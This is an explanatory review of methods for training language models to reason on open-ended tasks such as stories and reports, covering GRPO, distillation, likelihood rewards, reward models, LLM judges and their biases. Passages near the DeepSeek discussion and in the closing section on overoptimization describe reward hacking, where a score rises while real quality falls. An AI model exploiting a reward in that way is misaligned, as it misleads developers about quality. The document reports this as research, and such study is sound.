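# Training language models to reason in open-ended tasks: reinforcement learning, distillation and reasoning recovered from good outputs

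## How models are taught to reason, and what is missing when answers cannot be checked

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and a program draws one. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to write a working text before the answer, often thousands of tokens long, in which it tries approaches and corrects mistakes. Developers learned to teach this habit using mathematics and code, where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked automatically. An essay, a story, a piece of advice or a research report can be good in many different ways. Researchers call these tasks open-ended, and they disagree about how to train a model to reason on them.

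Take two prompts. One is a school exercise: add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 7. The other appears in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* by Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) and asks for a story. A god tells the narrator, "You can't speedrun an Isekai! It's not a game!", and the narrator answers, "Watch me." (An isekai is a Japanese genre in which someone from our world lands in another; to speedrun a video game is to finish it as fast as possible.)

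We write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning trace (the working text) and y for the output. In the exercise, z might contain the steps that the multiples are 7 × 1 up to 7 × 14, that 1 to 14 add up to 105, and that 7 × 105 is 735; y is 735. For the story, the trace that Wang and colleagues print contains an analysis of what the user wants, a hero named Hiro, and a plan for a beginning and a final battle. It then includes a comment that the plan is too straightforward, followed by added twists. The story is y. The model samples z first and then samples y given z, so a different trace makes different outputs likely.

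### Learning from answers a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) produces outputs, receives a number for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned more. The difficulty with stories is finding a way to assign the reward, a problem that doesn't arise for an exercise whose answer can be checked. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open language model of the same name, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a function returns a fixed positive value if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training used about 15,000 mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the model's answer and compares it with the known one, and about as many instructions with a constraint that a program can test.

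The recipe now in wide use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the exercise, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else:

| Attempt | What happens in the trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no slip | 735 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | counts 13 multiples | 637 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | counts 15 multiples | 840 | 0 | −0.58 |
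| 4 | takes 50 as the average multiple | 700 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column holds the advantage, which measures how far an attempt did better or worse than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. Two mechanisms restrain these changes, a limit on how far one update can usefully push a probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the advantage measures only an output's value relative to the others in its group. The older standard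 algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average reward instead. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have since produced many variants, some changing the optimisation and others changing how prompts and samples are picked.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Only the final answer is graded, and every token in the trace receives the advantage that answer earned. A habit such as double-checking therefore becomes more common only because attempts containing it end in the right number more often. An attempt that reaches the right number by luck, with a muddled trace, gets the same credit as one that reasons well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based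 LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the difficulty of assigning credit to the reward arriving only once, at the end of the whole response.

This signal is crude but effective. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a model that had not been fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. It sampled 16 attempts per question and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. However, DeepSeek notes that the model had already been exposed to a large volume of reasoning traces through the mathematics and code in the web pages and e-books it was first trained on.

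DeepSeek's mathematics set contained 26,000 problems whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. It excluded proofs because their correctness was too difficult to determine. The method therefore works only on tasks, mathematical or otherwise, whose answers a program can check.

### Learning from examples

The other way to train a model is to show it outputs and have it predict them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it rests on a quantity that returns throughout the subject. The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. For a long text that product is vanishingly small, so researchers take logarithms and add:

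log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

SFT adjusts the model to raise this log-probability for the example outputs. To compare texts of different lengths, one divides by the number of tokens T, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. The result is the perplexity:

PPL(y | x) = exp(−log p(y | x) / T)

Suppose a good human-written story for the second prompt opens "Hiro skipped the tutorial", and each word is one token. A model that has seen only the prompt might give the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The product is 1/128, its natural logarithm is −4.85, the average per token is −1.21, and the perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.4. Now suppose the model also sees, before the story, a trace in which Hiro has already decided to skip everything a game would make him sit through. If each word now gets 1/2, the product is 1/16 and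 the perplexity is exactly 2, so on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The trace has made the story less surprising to the model, but not necessarily better, since a string of clichés also has a low perplexity.

In SFT, the example for the exercise might be a textbook solution. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that solutions written by people often omit the reflection and checking a model needs to learn, and DeepSeek's researchers left SFT out of their first model for this reason. The example for the story is just the finished story, with none of the reflection or checking behind it, so the model learns to go from prompt to prose without planning anything.

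Distillation fills the gap by having a stronger model, the teacher, write both z and y, and then fine-tuning a weaker student on the pair. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a simple case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned for five passes on 920 old competition problems, each paired with a solution by DeepSeek-R1. The student beat three models that other groups had built from the same base by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of prompts. The size of the advantage varies, though. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons from developers' own reports. At DeepSeek, the distilled model averaged 71.55, against 58.45 for its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning alone. At the French company Mistral, the scores were 60.71 and 58.91.

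Distillation doesn't require a checkable answer. A teacher model can write a reasoning trace for a story as readily as for a sum. DeepSeek's own set of some 800,000 training examples includes a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", with a trace in which the teacher chooses an underwater setting, compares rhyme schemes and plans two stanzas. But checkable answers still help, because the teacher's mistakes can be filtered out. For mathematics, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and trained the student only on the correct ones. For the poem, a program could confirm only the last four words. DeepSeek had people verify outputs like this.

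### What goes wrong with the story

In the Hiro example, the policy can write four traces and four stories, but the four-attempt procedure then stops because there is no v(x, y) to score them. Partial checks are possible, such as whether the story exceeds a thousand words or whether the god appears in it. The constraints in Tülu 3 were of this sort. But a competent model soon passes all of them, and then every reward in the group is equal and every advantage is zero. The checks don't measure the differences a reader would care about, such as whether the ending is surprising or the joke stays funny to the last page. Any score that reflects those differences has to come from somebody's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

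Finished stories are available. Wang and colleagues gathered theirs from a web forum where people answer writing prompts and readers vote on the results, from out-of-copyright books in Project Gutenberg, and from public collections of instructions and responses. The votes give a rough measure of quality. The books had no prompts, so they had a language model invent them from the opening paragraphs. None of these sources contained the author's planning. More generally, *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed record of a thought process. In its formulation, a hidden thought comes first and the text follows from it, and a collection of web pages preserves only the text.

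For open-ended tasks, good outputs are plentiful, reasoning traces are scarce, and rewards are scarcer or at least less trustworthy. In the notation, there are many examples of x and y, hardly any of z, and no v.

### A claim to test

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning lacks a clear signal on open-ended tasks and has no good reward model to supply one. They also argue that distillation is too expensive and that the teacher's abilities limit the student's. They propose instead to start from a good output and search backwards for a reasoning trace that could have led to it. They were introducing their own method, so each part of their argument is worth checking.

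DeepSeek's results suggest that open-ended tasks do provide a training signal, but one that becomes less reliable with prolonged use. DeepSeek acknowledges that dependable rewards are hard to build for writing, yet it trained on general requests, including creative writing, using reward models that score outputs. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, which mixed such requests with checkable problems, the model went from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses. However, the test resembled the training, because the preferences behind the helpfulness reward came from a model prompted in Arena-Hard's own format. DeepSeek also limited the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it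 is meant to measure does not.

The complaint that distillation is expensive looks weaker than the complaint that it limits the student to the teacher's level. Querying proprietary models at scale is expensive, but DeepSeek-R1 is free to download, and DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours. The limit is more serious because a student that only imitates has no obvious way to learn what its teacher cannot do. How much that matters depends on how far below the teacher the student starts and how well the teacher writes, both of which have to be measured.

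### What a practitioner may hold

Which method is open to someone training a model on stories or reports depends mostly on what they already have.

| What is at hand | For the story of Hiro | Route it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | readers' choices between pairs of stories | train a reward model on the choices and use its score as the reward |
| A judge | a general language model, prompted to score or compare stories | use its verdicts directly as the reward |
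| Criteria | a written list, e.g. "the god's objection matters to the ending" | have a judge mark each item and combine the marks into a reward |
| Reference outputs | a story that readers voted up | reward traces that make it more probable; train a critic to tell it from the policy's own stories; or search for a trace that leads to it |
| A teacher | a stronger model that plans and writes stories | distil its traces and outputs |

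Preferences are the oldest of these resources. *RubricHub* (2026) gives a short history in which preferences came first, then checkable outcomes, and most recently written criteria, which are an attempt to cover tasks that have no ground truth. Human comparisons cost money, which is one reason to have a model do the comparing, but Pan and colleagues list annotation bias as a drawback. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes using judges in place of reward models under GRPO, and still counts creative writing as an open challenge. A list of criteria, or rubric, breaks one vague verdict into several narrower ones. It also makes training depend heavily on the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

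Reference outputs can be used in the most training methods, and they are also the most plentiful on the web. A likelihood reward measures how probable the known good output is under the policy after the policy's own trace, as calculated above for "Hiro skipped the tutorial". Wang and colleagues note that the VeriFree method already used such a reward on problems with checkable answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also uses experts' demonstrations to teach reasoning, without a checker for the task.

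These resources can be combined. A program can verify some of the facts in a research report but can't check a good deal of the rest, so someone training a model to write one can use more than one kind of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

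## Checking first whether reasoning improves the task

Most of these methods work on the trace, by rewarding it, distilling it or searching for it. This work is worthwhile only if a model writes a better story after writing a trace than without one. Researchers have now measured this many times on open-ended tasks. The results range from no gain to a clear gain, depending partly on how the model learned to think (developers' usual word for writing a trace) and partly on who judged the output.

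### How much thinking adds to writing

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with non-thinking counterparts on two writing and two mathematics benchmarks. WritingBench has over 1,200 tasks, from creative to legal writing, and a critic model fine-tuned for the purpose scores the responses. HelloBench consists of requests for long texts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the results. MATH500 and AIME 2025 contain competition problems with known answers. Each cell gives the score without thinking, the score with it, and the relative change.

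| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+10.5%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11.1%) | 20.9 → 67.3 (+221.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7.2%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99.3%) |

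Relative changes overstate the gain on AIME, where the models started with low scores. Math still improves far more than writing by a fairer measure, the share of points missed without thinking that the model gained with it. For Qwen3-30B, that share is 65% on AIME, 79% on MATH500 and 4% on WritingBench.

Only the Qwen3-8B row compares a model with itself, since a change of system prompt switches its thinking on. The other rows compare sibling models with different training, so something other than thinking could explain the differences in their scores. But Qwen3-8B's gains in writing are just as small, at 0.6 and 0.3 points.

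The judge can also be the reason a gain in score is small. If the scale is saturated, good outputs already score near the top and better ones can't score much higher. That probably isn't the problem here, because Qwen3-8B later reached 83.8 on WritingBench after Liu and colleagues' own training. Insensitivity is harder to rule out. If the judge gives a stale ending and a surprising one the same mark, the score won't rise, however much the reasoning trace improved the ending.

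### What the models write in their traces

Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in the reasoning traces. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label passages with five patterns: setting subgoals, verifying a result, backtracking from a mistake, working backwards from the target, and summarising progress. The model also judged whether each passage helped the output. On MATH500, verification and backtracking contributed much to correct answers. On WritingBench, the models mostly set subgoals and rarely verified or backtracked.

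In the story of Hiro, planning a beginning and a final battle is setting subgoals, and noticing that the plan is too straightforward and adding twists is backtracking. A model that only plans will keep a weak idea to the end, which would explain why its story is hardly better than one written without planning. Even fiction has plenty to check. Liu and colleagues list missed requirements, repetition and factual errors among the faults that a judge can identify and a writer can fix.

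The gap is plausible because training on checkable answers favours double-checking, while nothing comparable rewards a model for rereading its plot. But the analysis is correlational. The models may rarely check their stories because checking would do little to improve them, and only an experiment that adds checking could test this.

### Why a sum may gain more than a story

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice of one correct option among N. They derive a scaling law for the probability of choosing wrongly:

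E_direct = c · N^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

Here D is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs effectively vary, and c is a constant. A trace replaces the single choice with n smaller ones, which have m₁, …, m_n options and multiply to N. The errors of the steps at worst add up:

E_trace ≤ c · D^(−1/d) · (m₁^(2/d) + … + m_n^(2/d))

When d = 2, the exponents on N and m become 1. If N is 64, a direct choice has an error proportional to 64. Two steps of eight options give 8 + 8 = 16, and three steps of four give 12. Beyond about four steps the total rises, reaching about 28.5 at 24 steps, because each further step narrows the choice less and still adds its own chance of error. With only four options, two steps of two give 4, the same as a direct choice, so the trace doesn't reduce the error.

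The derivation assumes that each prompt has one correct answer and that the model can already recognise plausible next steps. This is true of mathematics, logic and code, which psychologists call convergent tasks. In a divergent task such as fiction, there are about as many acceptable outputs as there are possible prompts. Nadgir and colleagues say that their framework may not fully capture such tasks, and they tested reasoning only on synthetic puzzles and mathematics. The theory therefore explains the large gains in mathematics but doesn't predict whether reasoning improves fiction. A reasoning trace might help in a way the theory doesn't cover, for example by letting the model decide a story's ending before it writes the opening.

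### Training the model to think about everyday requests

Researchers who trained models to think on ordinary requests have found larger gains. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) introduced an early method, Thought Preference Optimization. Researchers at Meta and two universities prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write its thoughts before each response and sampled eight outputs per request. A judge model was given only the responses to evaluate. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the best output, including its thoughts, over the worst.

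Before training, prompting the model to think cut its win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the thinking model reached 52.5%, against 48.4% for a model trained the same way without thoughts. These are each model's best scores from up to four rounds of training; in the fourth round, the scores were 50.8% and 48.4%. Thinking also improved results on requests about marketing, health and translation, with GPT-4 as judge.

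Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model's score as the reward. For each thinking model, they trained a control in the same way but without reasoning traces. Under GRPO, the thinking models scored 3 to 8 points higher than their controls on the average of three chat benchmarks, and human evaluators also preferred one of the thinking models to its control.

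Their results for creative writing are less consistent. Thinking raised scores by 0.7 to 4.8 points in five of the six pairs, but lowered the score from 84.2 to 80.9 for the Llama base model that was first trained on examples. Thinking also lowered that model's score under both of the other reward models they tried, but not when a different teacher wrote its first examples.

Bhaskar and colleagues also offer one explanation for the small gains in *R2-Write*, which is that a model may need to practise thinking on open-ended tasks before thinking helps there. Models that had learned to think on mathematics did badly at chat and writing. For example, a Llama model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.0 on the creative-writing benchmark. Their best chat-trained model also reasoned differently after training. It listed the constraints first, grouped ideas into themes, and went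 back to refine earlier parts of its plan, which is close to the revising that Liu and colleagues found missing.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer tests of existing models mostly find small effects. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found that prompting models for step-by-step reasoning moved their average quality score on filling gaps in narratives from 3.80 to 3.82. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in emotional-support conversations, each with thinking on and off. The pooled change was +0.17 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They had earlier concluded from comparisons between different models that reasoning hurt, but they withdrew that conclusion after the controlled test.

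Human readers were also divided. In a blind comparison for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. They chose GPT-5 over the older, non-reasoning GPT-4o in 60.0% of votes, or 62.9% when GPT-5 reasoned for longer. But they chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, in only 42.9%. The uncertainty intervals for all three figures include 50%. Readers found R1's stories more moving (61.4%) but tended to find V3's more engaging. An ensemble of LLM judges preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers preferred it in 55.2% of votes, so an automatic judge can exaggerate a gain as well as miss one.

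Reasoning can also reduce variety, which an average quality score may not show. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), thinking made Qwen3-8B's research ideas less diverse. The distance between its mix of ideas and the human mix rose from 0.38 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved in the same direction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found little meaningful difference for fiction, with thinking making Qwen3's stories more alike and OLMo 3.1's less alike.

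### Better prose without a trace

If a model's weakness is in its sentences, the problem may not be that it lacks a plan. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked writers with graduate training in fiction and several AI models to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared the excerpts blind. When the models were given only instructions and examples, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one.

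The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors, with no reasoning traces. The odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87, which corresponds to a 58% chance that an expert preferred the AI excerpt. The chance was 74% for fidelity to the author's style. The 516 general readers favoured the fine-tuned model by wider margins. Fine-tuning removed much of what marked the text as machine-written, including its density of clichés. A leading AI detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's excerpts, compared with 97% before fine-tuning. The median cost was $81 per author.

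No model in *R2-Write* gained nearly this much from thinking, though the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The task also suited the method, because every prompt specified the content in detail, so much of the planning was already done, and 450 words leave little room for a plot to go wrong. The experiment is a strong reason to try plain fine-tuning first when the problem is style. It didn't test whether a fine-tuned model could plan a novel or a report that reconciles forty sources.

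### A test to run before training

Before building anything, a practitioner can test whether reasoning improves their own task. They can collect prompts like those the model will face and have the model to be trained generate one output per prompt with thinking on and one with it off, using the same weights, length limit and sampling settings. They can then remove the reasoning traces, shuffle the order, and ask readers which output is better.

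The comparison can mislead if the model still reasons with thinking off. Some commercial models can't turn thinking off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest level. A model with thinking off may also reason in its visible answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses to questions with free-form answers when thinking was disabled. A quick read of the "off" outputs will show whether they open with a plan.

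The number of pairs depends on the smallest win rate p worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p · (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a true win rate of 55% requires 783 pairs, each with a different prompt and one vote. A 60% win rate requires 194 pairs, and a 65% win rate requires 85. In the psychological-depth study, readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair of stories, so 783 pairs would take 23 to 91 hours to read. About 200 pairs are enough for someone who would train a reasoning model only for a large improvement.

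An extra vote on the same pair adds less information than a vote on a new pair, because readers partly agree. If each pair gets k votes with correlation ρ between them, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert readers had an agreement of 0.41 on quality before fine-tuning. With that value as ρ, a test with three votes per pair would need roughly 1,425 votes on 475 pairs.

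The votes should also come from many readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one reader chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%. If readers' personal rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error with seven readers cannot fall below about 4.5 points however many pairs they read, which is nearly as large as the effect in question. Published intervals can understate this uncertainty. The paper's September 2026 version gave an interval of 52.6 to 69.5% for a 60.0% preference for GPT-5, and the November version gave 43.4 to 77.5% for the same preference.

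If thinking clearly improves the model's outputs, that is a good reason to go on to the training methods. A null result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the traces the model writes now. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have failed this test before Thought Preference Optimization and passed it afterwards. After a null result, the next step is a small training run, with a control model trained on the same outputs without traces. This takes more work than reading outputs, but it tests the kind of model the practitioner intends to build.

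## Rewarding outputs with a reward model or a judge

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every story the policy writes, which can come from a reward model trained on readers' choices between two stories or from a prompted judge. Choices are easier to collect than scores, because people who can't rate a story out of ten can usually say which of two they prefer. Most problems with these rewards arise because reward models and judges will score any text, including texts unlike any that people judged.

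### From pairs of stories to a score

Suppose readers saw two stories about Hiro and preferred the one in which skipping the tutorial costs him later. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it computes a single number r(x, y) instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

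P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If the model gives the preferred story 1.2 and the other 0.2, the predicted share of readers who would choose the first is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the scores is almost three times as large. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Such a constant doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

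The policy then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model π_ref. KL is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's outputs, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a finite set of texts. Pan and colleagues explain that as training changes the policy, its outputs move further from those texts, and the reward model has to extrapolate. They add that even small rewordings can change a score substantially.

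### Noise and bias

Take a judge that picks the better of two stories with probability p, independently each time. A majority of n verdicts is right 95% of the time when n is roughly

n = 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For a judge that is right 53% of the time, this gives 2.706 × 0.2491 / 0.0009, or about 750 comparisons to order one pair of stories. The approximation is poor for small n, so exact binomial probabilities are better for an 80% judge. The majority of five comparisons is right 94.2% of the time and the majority of seven is right 96.7% of the time, so seven are enough. A 60% judge needs about 65 comparisons, and a 73% judge needs 11.

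Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts because errors on different prompts partly cancel, but they still weaken the signal. If a right verdict counts +1 and a wrong one −1, the average is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's accuracy. That gives 0.60 for the 80% judge and 0.06 for the 53% judge. GRPO can amplify small errors because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Four stories scored 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if they had scored 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50. If the stories are equally good and the differences are noise, the noise affects the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

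The errors often aren't independent, although all of this assumes that they are. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built a test from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where readers vote on stories. In its raw pairs, the story with more votes was also the longer one 65.25% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer story would have been right that often. Collecting more verdicts from it would have repeated the same answers, and a policy trained on it would learn to write long stories.

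Testing a judge only once per pair doesn't show whether its errors come from noise or bias. A judge with 53% accuracy could have a 53% chance of being right on every pair, or it could always be right on about 53% of pairs and always wrong on the others. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments of each pair would improve the first judge's accuracy but not the second's.

### How often judges agree with readers

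Fein and colleagues removed the length bias by discarding pairs until the preferred story was the longer one in half of them. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story had been posted later, so that its lead couldn't be due to having had more time to collect votes. This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 older pairs for training.

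The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs, while small open models agreed on 56 to 60%. A Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the older pairs, reached 78%. Cleaning the data mattered more than having a lot of it. When Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 395,000 loosely filtered pairs, its accuracy stalled at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs matched for posting time but not for length, accuracy stalled at 70%, and the model mostly chose the longer story.

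Reddit voters don't represent all readers, and the test stories in *LitBench* were written by people, whereas a policy in training is judged on its own stories. The paper's most informative result therefore comes from a smaller experiment, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and the trained reward model picked the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the model's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41% of the time. They did favour the top picks, but the margin is small for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance as a judge of the same stories.

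Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove everything except taste. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. Eleven trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3, after a filter had discarded texts with errors of grammar, fact or instruction. A pair survived only if two of three annotators agreed on its direction, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were comparable. Some of the results, in per cent:

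| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reward model that reasons first | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reward model that reasons first | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reward model that reasons first | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
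| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 (high effort) | prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the 14 prompted judges 53.9%. Ying and colleagues describe both figures as no better than chance, but individual scores varied more than chance would produce. A judge that guessed on 600 pairs would score within about four points of 50%, but o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese. It disagreed with the annotators systematically, so taking more votes from it would make the reward worse.

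Other numbers from the paper need some care. It emphasizes that a single model's scores vary widely between genres, falling as low as 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so 18.2% probably means two right out of eleven. Two of the scalar models also have English scores that match to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% slightly uncertain. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) still includes 263 of the benchmark's pairs, with a median length of about 2,179 tokens.

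### Judging research ideas

Researchers have tested newer models' judgement more on research proposals than on stories. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten researchers to score them. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, the labels they gave with strong confidence matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score, and estimated human accuracy on these is 77%.

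The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Every other model scored within the range of guessing. The benchmark is imprecise because it has only 92 pairs, so a guesser could score anywhere from 40 to 60%. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used few tokens and no web search.

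The low initial agreement also limits how often any judge can match the experts' labels. Suppose there is a true preference and each expert independently reports it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 53% of the time, q is about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would match one expert's label from before discussion only 62% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels needs far more of them than it would if they were accurate, for the same reason that a 60% judge needs so many votes.

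Many judges make the same errors, so asking several of them does not correct these errors. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models 1,099 real machine-learning proposals for their benchmark *SoundnessBench* and found a persistent bias towards optimism. Models also tend to prefer their own work, which is a problem when the judge and the policy share origins. Pan and colleagues list this self-preference among the weaknesses of letting AI models provide the reward.

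Some of the apparent error is a difference in taste between raters. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores for research ideas. In predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, the model trained on Haiku's ratings was 9 points more accurate than one trained on another language model's ratings. For Gemini's scores, the model trained on Gemini's ratings had an 8-point advantage. A reward model for stories will likewise reproduce its raters' taste, so a developer should know whose ratings it was trained on.

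### What happens when training pushes on the score

A judge's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of texts, but reinforcement learning searches for texts that score highly, including those the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of the human and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked both the gold score and the smaller models' scores.

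The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the penalty. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is 12.2, while the measured score rises throughout. Larger reward models and more preference data postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size learned hardly anything.

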